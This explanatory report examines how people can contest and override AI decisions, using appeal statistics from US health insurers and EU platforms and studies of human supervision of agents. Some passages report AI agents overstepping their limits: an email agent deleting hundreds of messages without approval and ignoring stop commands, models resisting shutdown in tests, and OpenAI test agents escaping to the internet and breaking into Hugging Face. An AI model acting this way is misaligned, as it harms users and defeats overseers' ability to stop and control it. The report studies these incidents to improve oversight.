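| Traceability, 0.12 | Up to 2 for each of five aspects of the logs, such as detail, access and retention | 8/10 → 0.096 | 5/10 → 0.060 |
| Safeguards, 0.12 | 1 if there are any | 1/1 → 0.120 | 1/1 → 0.120 |
| Adaptivity, 0.10 | 1 for correcting individual decisions, 2 for regularly improving the system from feedback | 2/2 → 0.100 | 1/2 → 0.050 |
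| Auditing, 0.10 | 1 for internal audits, 2 for independent ones | 2/2 → 0.100 | 0/2 → 0 |
| Ease of contesting, 0.07 | 1 for each of ten features, such as free appeals and clear timelines | 7/10 → 0.049 | 4/10 → 0.028 |
| Explanation quality, 0.07 | Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5 | 35/50 → 0.049 | 30/50 → 0.042 |
| Total | | 0.784 | 0.570 |

Airline A wins comfortably, but the traveller would be much better off with Airline B, where a clerk could restore her seat until 15:02.

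Different weights would not fix this. Moreira and colleagues allow other weights that keep the same order of importance, with explainability at the top. But Airline A does at least as well as Airline B in every row, so no set of weights could put Airline B ahead. The problem is that no row covers whether a person who wins a challenge gets back what she lost. Adaptivity comes closest, but it gives an airline more credit for improving its agent for future customers than for correcting the decision about the current customer. An airline also earns the point for clear timelines whether it answers in ten minutes or ten working days.

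Because the scale is a sum, high marks on other properties can also make up for a complete lack of contestability. A system that nobody can contest, with no points for openness or ease of contesting, can still score 0.81. It would do badly on the success rate of whichever group succeeds least often, which is part of the paper's formal definition of contestability but not one of the eight properties.

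Moreira and colleagues applied the scale to three systems, using descriptions they wrote themselves. An AI tool for reading chest X-rays scored 0.551, a bank's credit-scoring system 0.44 and a news recommender 0.32. The last two totals contain arithmetic errors, since the rows add up to 0.513 and 0.376. The X-ray tool ranks first even with the corrected totals, although patients have no way to appeal and the bank's applicants do. The bank received only one point for openness because only applicants could challenge a decision, but the questionnaire awards two points if end-users can. It also received full marks for safeguards despite offering no guarantee against retaliation. Since the scale's own designers applied it inconsistently, two companies scoring themselves are unlikely to apply it the same way, and each has an interest in a high score.

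The questionnaire is more useful as a checklist. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), which has its own questions on contestability, reports that most frameworks for responsible AI do not explicitly include the principle, so some deployers may never have considered it. They can go through a list before launch, when there are no appeals to study, and an outsider can verify many of the answers, such as whether the deployer keeps logs for a year. At the hospital, the exercise pointed to some fairly easy improvements, including telling patients about their rights and creating a formal appeal. A deployer should publish each answer instead of the total. It should also treat a few items as essential, so that an agent fails if the people it affects have no route to a reviewer or no prospect of a remedy.

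Nobody appears to have checked any such score against real outcomes. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that their assessments are subjective and report no comparison with what happened to people who complained. A proper check would involve scoring many deployed agents and testing whether those with higher scores also do better in live tests and correct more of their mistakes on appeal.

### Challenges as counter-arguments

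Some researchers want the system itself to weigh a challenge. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a contestable system must be able to explain its decisions, receive grounds for a challenge, discuss them with the challenger and change its decision-making if the challenge succeeds. It recommends computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents claims as arguments that support or attack one another. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes contesting a decision as a dialogue in which the organisation and the affected person must each answer the other's last argument with a stronger one. The appeal succeeds if the organisation cannot answer.

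*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which each argument has a strength between 0 and 1. DF-QuAD, one of the standard formulas, could handle the traveller's case as follows. The claim "she asked to cancel her flight" starts at 0.5, and the agent acts on any claim that ends above 0.5. Her words "please cancel it" support the claim with a strength of 0.6. This closes 60% of the gap between 0.5 and 1, so the claim rises to 0.8 and the agent cancels.

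The traveller then objects that the sentence was about her bag, an attack with a strength of 0.9. The formula subtracts each strength from 1, giving 0.1 for the attack and 0.4 for the support, then takes the difference: 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Because the result is negative, the claim loses 30% of its starting value and falls to 0.35, and the cancellation no longer stands.

Each link between arguments also has a weight representing how relevant one is to the other. If the airline gave the traveller's objection a weight of 0.5, its effective strength would be 0.45. The difference would become 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15, the claim would end at 0.575, and she would lose.

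Whoever sets the weights can decide the dispute. Yin and colleagues offer an algorithm, tested on synthetic examples, that adjusts the weights until a claim reaches a desired strength. This makes sense for a film recommender, where the weights represent the user's own tastes, but an airline and its passenger would want opposite results. Dignum and colleagues partly address this problem by letting people dispute the strength of an argument as well. One advantage of the approach is that it leaves a record of which argument settled the matter. No complete system of this kind has been built yet, and Leofante and colleagues expect building one to take considerable engineering work.

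### From one decision to a chain of actions

The formal definition of a wrong decision assumes a single yes-or-no choice about a single person, but the airline's agent interpreted the message, found the booking, cancelled the seat, applied the fare rules and resold the seat. Most of these steps were correct given the ones before. A passenger who cancels a non-refundable ticket is not owed a refund, so a reviewer who checked only the refund would find nothing wrong. A definition for agents therefore has to cover the whole run. The traveller should be able to contest the earliest mistaken step, and if she succeeds, the airline should reconsider every later step that relied on it. Longer runs are also more likely to contain an error. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a run of 20 steps contains at least one error about 18% of the time.

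A yes-or-no choice also leaves out the best response to an ambiguous message, which is to ask what it means. For an agent, "correct" should cover a set of acceptable actions, and the agent should need more certainty before doing something hard to undo. Permission matters separately from the outcome. An agent that cancels a flight without authorisation has acted wrongly even if the passenger would have missed the flight anyway.

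What-if queries become harder too. If the airline changed "it" to "the bag" and ran the agent again, the result might differ for unrelated reasons, because seat availability had changed or because the model's output varies between runs. To isolate the effect of the wording, the airline would have to replay the run several times with the original responses from its booking system.

Finally, overturning a decision may no longer fix anything. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can often still approve it a month later, but if the airline voids its cancellation at 14:20, it may have no seat to give back. A score for agents therefore has to include the length of the override window, whether anyone can act within it and what remedy remains afterwards. Moreira and colleagues record a system's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 10 but do not count it in the score, and they acknowledge that their framework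 does not fully cover very fast systems. Scoring each type of action separately would also be better than averaging across them. An airline's agent might be easy to correct when it assigns someone the wrong seat and almost impossible to correct when it cancels a booking for the last seat on the plane, and an average could hide that difference.

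## What do appeal and reversal rates show?

Outsiders can use a checklist to describe an appeals process before anyone has used it, and once the system is running they can also count how many people appeal and how often they win. Two fields have large-scale published counts: American health insurance, where insurers refuse to cover care that a doctor has ordered, and European social media, where platforms remove posts and suspend accounts.

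### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

More than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. Nearly all of these plans require prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment in advance. The health-policy research group KFF compiled the latest full counts in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, or 7.7%, in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals. The reversal rate, the share of appealed outcomes that a review changes, was 80.7%, including decisions that the insurers changed only in part.

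If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal and *o* is the reversal rate, appeals changed *a* × *o* of all refusals. Here that is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%, about 380,000 refusals. The reversal rate doesn't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong, because nobody knows how a reviewer would have decided the other 3.6 million that people did not appeal.

The share of refusals that would be reversed on appeal is 9.3% if reviewers would have upheld all the unappealed ones, and 97.8% if they would have reversed them all. In general, the share lies between *a* × *o* and *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*), where *a* is the appeal rate and *o* is the reversal rate, so the range is very wide when few people appeal. If the unappealed refusals were no more likely to be wrong than the appealed ones, the share cannot exceed the reversal rate of 80.7%. That assumption is reasonable if people mostly appeal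 when they have a strong case, but not if many people with strong cases are too ill to appeal.

National averages also hide large differences between types of care. The health department's inspector general examined June 2024 requests to 19 insurers for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The first three columns of figures below come from KFF's summary of the results, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last two are calculated with the formulas above.

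| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals changed on appeal | Possible share if everyone had appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 13–77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 13–82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 17–99% |

Appeals changed a similar share of nursing care refusals and long-term hospital care refusals, although the reversal rate makes the nursing care refusals look far worse. Because insurers refuse long-term hospital care much more often, someone who requests it is about four times as likely as someone who requests nursing care to receive a refusal that the insurer later reverses (8.4% of requests against 2.1%). The inspector general still had good reason to worry about the 95% reversal rate. The American Medical Association's *OIG reports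 blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general as saying that the rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed".

A reversal does not always mean the original decision was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal, in which case the insurer was right to refuse on the evidence it had. An insurer may also reverse a refusal for strategic reasons. If it upholds the refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to reverse the ones it gets.

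Figures for 2025 are consistent with this. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, but 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Of the three, only Medicare Advantage has automatic outside review. The patients and treatments also differ, so that review may explain only part of the gap. The 2025 figures can't replace the 2024 ones, because insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so *a* × *o* can't be calculated.

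Refusal rates can also be misleading. In 2024 UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance required three times as many requests per member, so both refused about 0.13 requests per member. An airline could similarly make its agent look better by counting every seat change and meal request as an action, along with cancellations.

None of these counts separates refusals by software from refusals by people. Insurers use AI to review requests, and KFF attributes their typical response time of about a day at least partly to such technology. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or refuse with the help of technology such as AI. Until plans report this, the figures cannot show whether automated refusals are more or less reliable than human ones.

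### Removed posts and suspended accounts

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions directly to platforms, which reversed 30% of them.

The total number of decisions is much larger. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which platforms must submit a record of each restriction, lists 3.8 billion restrictions from 367 platforms over six months. If every half-year had a similar volume, users would have appealed roughly 1% of decisions and won reversals of about 0.3%. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since volumes vary and many records concern product listings rather than posts.

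Platforms labelled 43% of the decisions in the database as fully automated, but the label is unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the records of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no records as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, although it made them almost instantly. TikTok is clearer about its practice. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and according to Drecksler (2026), who edits an e-commerce newsletter, 94.1% of those removals had no human review.

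TikTok also reports that 97.6% of its automated removals were correct, which can be consistent with a 30% reversal rate across platforms. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 24 of them wrongly. Forty people appeal and twelve of them win. The reversal rate is 30%, the error rate is 2.4%, and half of the wrongly removed posts are never restored. The reported error rate depends heavily on how a platform decides that a removal was correct. If it counts every removal as correct unless someone appeals successfully, its reported error rate equals *a* × *o*.

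The Act's outside dispute bodies receive far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about six platforms, received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About half were eligible. The Centre made 10,285 decisions, after an average of 65 days. It saw the disputed content in 2,907 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. In the other 7,378, the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Counting these defaults as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, although nobody had examined whether the platform was right in those cases.

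The default decisions mostly concern suspended accounts. Users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied enough material for the Centre to review fewer than 150. It sided with the user in about a third of those it reviewed. It decided the unreviewed disputes in the user's favour by default, but platforms were free to ignore those decisions.

Platforms vary widely in how often they comply with reviewers' decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes results from User Rights, a German dispute body where some of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, but in fewer than 7% of those against Meta. A reversal rate that counts only reviewers' decisions would miss this difference.

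### When is a low rate good news?

A low reversal rate can mean that the original decisions were sound or that reviewers approve whatever comes before them. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested how platforms respond to reports of illegal content and to complaints when they refuse to act. Arimont (2026) cites the results in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a parliamentary question to the European Commission. The share of successful complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. It seems more likely that reviewers became less willing to reverse decisions than that first decisions improved, because platforms removed only 57% of the content that HateAid considered illegal, even after it had used every available remedy.

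A reversal rate of zero may be even less informative. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals against how the company handled earlier reports. Automattic approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid. Unless outsiders can see why those 159 were classed as invalid, they can learn almost nothing about the original decisions from the zero rate.

High reversal rates are just as ambiguous. They may come from careful reviewers correcting a careless first stage, which helps people who appeal but leaves the errors in place for everyone else. A company might even save money this way. If an insurer refuses 100 valid requests and only 18 patients appeal, it can reverse all 18 refusals, giving it a reversal rate of 100%, and still avoid paying for the other 82.

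### Who does not appeal?

Some people never learn that they can appeal. Platforms are supposed to tell users about the outside dispute bodies, but Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) called these bodies "Europe's best-kept secret". Others find the process too difficult. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions does not meet the Act's requirements. Others expect no answer, as in the survey of social media users mentioned earlier.

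Delay also discourages people from appealing, especially when waiting is expensive. In the inspector general's data, an initial refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five or six days on average. Many patients pay a daily charge while they remain in hospital. A family might reasonably use its own money to pay for a nursing home, or take the patient home, rather than wait for an appeal it would probably win.

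Appeal rates also seem to depend on how much is at stake and on the resources of whoever files the appeal. Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed refusals of long-term hospital stays twice as often as refusals of nursing stays. The hospital stays cost traditional Medicare, the government-run version, about $43,000 each, and the nursing stays about $16,000. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for repeated ambulance transport but only 1.5% of those for certain medical equipment such as wheelchairs and artificial limbs. Ambulance companies may be more willing to appeal because one refusal can affect many trips. The people who appeal most often don't necessarily have the best cases, since only 26.3% of the ambulance appeals succeeded, compared with 63.9% of those for equipment.

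These figures give little information about which patients drop out. Insurers report their Medicare Advantage appeals for whole contracts, which usually combine several plans, so researchers cannot use the counts to compare rich and poor patients or people with and without a relative to help. A deployer could learn more by recording whether each person opened the notice, started the form, submitted it and supplied the requested evidence.

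In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine that an algorithm had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The scenario came from a system that Amsterdam had designed but never deployed. Participants wanted things that a web form returning a standard answer doesn't provide: to discuss the information with officials and outside advisers, to get support from the city and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible.

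### Feeling heard and being put right

Appeals are also supposed to make people feel fairly treated, but experiments on this have given mixed results. In a large online experiment in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several ways of appealing a social media platform's decision. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In a 2023 study by Yurrita and colleagues, 267 participants considered a fictional loan application. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did.

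In a third study, published in 2022, Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. One reason they gave for considering a process fair was that it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome. If so, a company could improve its fairness ratings by making people more hopeful of winning, without correcting more errors.

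Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from frustrated users, many of whom have formally won their case by default but have not got their account back. A deployer therefore needs to measure both how people felt about the process and what happened to the action they challenged. Surveying only the people who finished an appeal would miss those who gave up.

### Contests outside the appeals process

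People whose appeals fail sometimes go to court, a regulator or the press, and appeal statistics don't count these challenges. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 of them in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They gathered cases from an AI incident database, earlier research and news coverage, and kept those in which identifiable people had made specific demands of whoever was responsible for a system. Three researchers coded each case from news reports, official statements and legal documents.

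They found four kinds of challenger. People harmed directly tend to file complaints or sue. Public-interest groups coordinate related cases, bring class actions and run campaigns, often for people whose harm is hard to trace to one decision. Unions, professional bodies and groups of employees also organise protests and boycotts, sometimes before any harm has occurred. Regulators act as challengers when gaps in the law or national borders prevent them from simply imposing a result.

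Organisations usually resisted, and Pi and colleagues sort their tactics into six groups:

- **Denying responsibility.** Air Canada argued that a chatbot that had misinformed a customer about fares was "a separate legal entity".
- **Denying or playing down harm.** An executive at an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, and the charity acknowledged the problem only after evidence emerged.
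- **Restricting who can challenge, when and where.** Arkansas argued that people whose home care it had cut must exhaust its internal appeals before going to court. The state's Supreme Court disagreed.
- **Defending the algorithm.** Britain's prime minister called the grades from a 2020 exam algorithm "robust" shortly before the government abandoned them.
- **Withholding information.** Idaho claimed that the formula it used to set disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret.
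- **Conceding a little, or slowly.** Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula but had not finished by 2026.

Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit or any change to the algorithm. Such exceptions would raise the reversal rate in appeal statistics, so the system would appear to be correcting its mistakes.

Four challenges, including those to the British exam grades and the charity's chatbot, succeeded within a year. In each case, the harm was immediate, people could see who had caused it, and the organisation had a cheap alternative. The first two conditions also hold for a wrongly cancelled flight, and the third often does while the seat is still free. However, one lost seat rarely attracts public attention. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, so their cases lean towards prominent disputes and cannot show how often challenges succeed in general.

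### What an agent's deployer would have to count

Insurers and platforms publish appeal figures because regulators require them to. Those rules don't cover an airline's booking agent, so an airline that published such figures would do so voluntarily, and it would need to include more than a reversal rate.

Suppose an airline's AI agent cancels 10,000 bookings in a month. Passengers appeal 200 of the cancellations, and staff reverse 150. The reversal rate is 75%. The airline knows that 1.5% of all cancellations were errors, but the true error rate could be as high as 99.5%. To narrow this range, staff compare a random sample of 400 of the 9,800 unappealed cancellations with the passengers' original messages. They find 12 mistakes, or 3%, which suggests about 294 mistakes among all 9,800.

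The agent therefore made roughly 444 mistakes, an error rate of 4.4%, and appeals caught about a third of them. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.2% to 6.6%, but that range is far more informative than the one from appeals alone. The estimate assumes that staff judge both the appeals and the sample correctly, so a second person should recheck some of each without seeing the first verdict. The airline should also record how many of the 150 passengers who won their appeals actually flew on their original booking, since it may have resold some of the seats.

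## Can a person stop an agent in time?

Once an airline has resold a cancelled seat and the buyer has flown, an appeal cannot return the seat to the original passenger. To prevent this, someone must notice the cancellation, decide that it was wrong and stop the resale before the override window closes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to act.

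One way to express override capacity is as a probability. Let *n* be the time someone takes to notice an action, *d* the time to decide, *h* the time to halt it and *w* the length of the override window. Override capacity is the share of consequential actions for which *n* + *d* + *h* < *w*. If nobody ever notices an action, *n* is infinite and the action counts as one that nobody could stop.

In the earlier example, *w* was eleven minutes. Suppose the traveller reads the airline's notice after two minutes and takes another minute to realise that the agent has cancelled her flight. She waits four minutes for a clerk in the chat, who needs one minute to hold the seat. The total is eight minutes, so she can keep her seat. If she had read the notice after eight minutes instead of two, the total would have been fourteen minutes and she would have lost the seat.

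Suppose half of the airline's passengers read a cancellation notice after two minutes, a quarter after eight minutes, and a quarter after more than an hour. The table shows how different arrangements would change the result.

| Arrangement | Read after 2 minutes (50%) | Read after 8 minutes (25%) | Read after more than an hour (25%) | Override capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk in the chat, seat resold after 11 minutes | 8 minutes, in time | 14 minutes, too late | Too late | 50% |
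| Button that holds the seat at once, seat resold after 11 minutes | 3 minutes, in time | 9 minutes, in time | Too late | 75% |
| Clerk in the chat, seat resold after 60 minutes | 8 minutes, in time | 14 minutes, in time | Too late | 75% |
| Button, and seat resold after 60 minutes | 3 minutes, in time | 9 minutes, in time | Too late | 75% |
| No clerk on a Sunday night, seat resold after 11 minutes | Too late | Too late | Too late | 0% |

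The button and the longer hold help the same quarter of passengers, so having both is no better than having one. The passengers who read the notice late need something else, such as a phone call.

Average times can hide such failures. If half of all cancelled seats resell in two minutes and half in two hours, the average window is 61 minutes, but passengers who need eight minutes would still lose half the seats. The airline can't calculate override capacity directly from its records, because nobody tries to stop a cancellation they asked for. It would have to estimate the figure from known mistakes and test bookings.

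### Why a stop button proves little

A stop button shortens only *h*. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives an example from outside AI. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, although the danger was visible and anyone was allowed to press it. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

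The same month, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had the opposite problem with an agent called OpenClaw, which she had let work on her email. In a Fortune column, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) recounts that Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages. "I couldn’t stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had repeatedly told it to stop.

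Yue, who called the incident a "rookie mistake", had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it behaved well. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains that her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, which shortens an agent's working record when it grows too long, and that the instruction to wait for approval was lost. The agent then binned or archived hundreds of emails.

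Yue apparently noticed and decided quickly, so most of the delay was in halting the agent. Each email had its own override window, which closed almost at once, so her run to the computer could save only the emails that the agent had not yet reached. An agent that deletes two emails a second deletes 120 in a minute. Her experience also suggests that a stop control shouldn't depend on the model following a message that says "stop". Ending the program on the computer works however the model responds to messages.

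Public information about stop controls is patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way for users to pause or stop them. Four carried out tasks autonomously with no documented stop control: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in until a task was finished. Five agents offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live.

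These counts cover what companies publish, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the controls. They invited every developer to correct its entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. Some agents may have stop controls that their developers have not documented, and some documented controls may fail as Yue's did.

They also found that some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents or withdraw the deployment, but not stop just one agent. That probably slows the decision as well. An airline clerk who sees one wrong cancellation would have to weigh one passenger's seat against service for everyone else, and would probably ask a manager first. Governments can face the same difficulty. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew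 both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July.

Some models have also resisted being stopped in tests, although Perez found only two comparable cases among 1,213 real incidents.

### Do people notice the mistake?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent through six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two it made an error that an automatic check caught, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it made an error that the check missed. The researchers warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

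Participants could read the code, run it, edit it and question the agent, and they moved on only when they were satisfied, so the override window was in effect unlimited. They readily identified the errors that the check exposed, but they found and fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

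Under those conditions, override capacity for hidden errors would have been at most 39%, even with a perfect stop button. A shorter window would probably have lowered it further. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, but 10.8 minutes is nearly all of the traveller's window.

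The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Beginner programmers resolved 17% of hidden errors and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who had just seen a visible failure caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the next task, but only one of 11 if a correct task came in between. Only six people were in that last group, so this is weak evidence that alertness fades so quickly.

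Success rates on these small programming exercises ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task. A traveller has an advantage over the participants because she knows what she meant by "it". An airline clerk who sees only "customer requested cancellation" in the log is in a worse position because the record looks fine.

People who supervise an agent on live websites have less time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision on pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms and misleading defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which left the job unfinished. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.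 Supervisors also paid less attention to parts of the page that the agent wasn't using.

Companies can also be slow to notice a problem, and a faster off switch does not shorten that delay. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal security test found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) adds that, according to researchers, warning signs had appeared two months earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

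### How people supervise agents at work

The largest study of everyday supervision is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which sells agents. It analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the interface other businesses use to build agents on Anthropic's models.

At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between one pause and the next.

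Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. People also interrupt for reasons other than preventing harm. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate therefore measures how often people stepped in, but not whether they did so in time or how many harmful actions they missed.

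When an agent asks for approval, it waits for the answer, so the supervisor only has to recognise a bad action. With automatic approval, the agent keeps working, so the supervisor must also notice the bad action in time to interrupt it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who looked away for a minute would usually come back to finished work. The 99.9th percentile turn length nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

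Asking for approval may not achieve much either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. That figure alone doesn't show whether they review requests carefully. If 3% of proposed actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who refused 3% at random and caught almost none of the harmful ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people stop paying close attention after repeated requests. The company has since made a more automatic mode the default on most plans, saying that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested.

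Among agents built by other businesses, people were less involved in complex tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message.

Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Stopping to ask means the user doesn't have to notice the problem, but it works only if the agent detects that something is unclear. The airline's agent chose the wrong meaning of "it" without asking.

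Only 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). If such calls were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many runs would contain none and others would contain several.

For most of these classifications, Anthropic had its language model, Claude, judge whether each call involved a human, how risky it was and whether anyone could reverse it. Privacy rules prevented researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. When they validated the method on other data, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figures of 87% and 67% are therefore upper limits.

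Claude also judged each call from outside businesses in isolation, because Anthropic could not reliably link calls into complete runs. Deleting a file may look reversible if there is a backup, but an earlier call may have deleted the backup. The data did not separate real actions from tests, and people may have reviewed some actions without the data showing it. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test work before releasing it, an option that supervisors of a booking agent rarely have.

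### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez instead examined 1,400 incidents that had already gone wrong, drawn from the public database that also records Yue's case. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules set in advance. Removing cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

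In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Among the other 241, companies or other private organisations withdrew or suspended the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in 32, or 13% of the stops and less than 3% of all incidents.

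Many of these stops came too late for the first people harmed. The study counts Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests as a stop, although the suspension followed a pedestrian's death. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after a completed harm is not a stop, so the study excludes a shopping mall that took its security robots out of service days after one hit a small child. Both Uber's programme and the robots could have hurt more people, so the risk of further harm does not seem to explain why the two cases were treated differently. The 20% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often someone acts within the override window.

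Perez also sorted the 972 incidents without a stop by what was missing. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not, as with the escalator. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) to carry it out. One example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had a process for suspending it.

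The pattern reversed for more autonomous systems. Authority was the missing element in 87% of cases involving tools with no autonomy, but in only 14% of those involving systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 cases in this second group. But most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, which is too few to say much about an airline's booking agent.

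Autonomous systems were also more likely to be stopped by someone or something (32% of incidents, compared with 18% for tools with no autonomy). Institutions may be warier of autonomous systems, or the systems may be more dangerous, but the data cannot show which.

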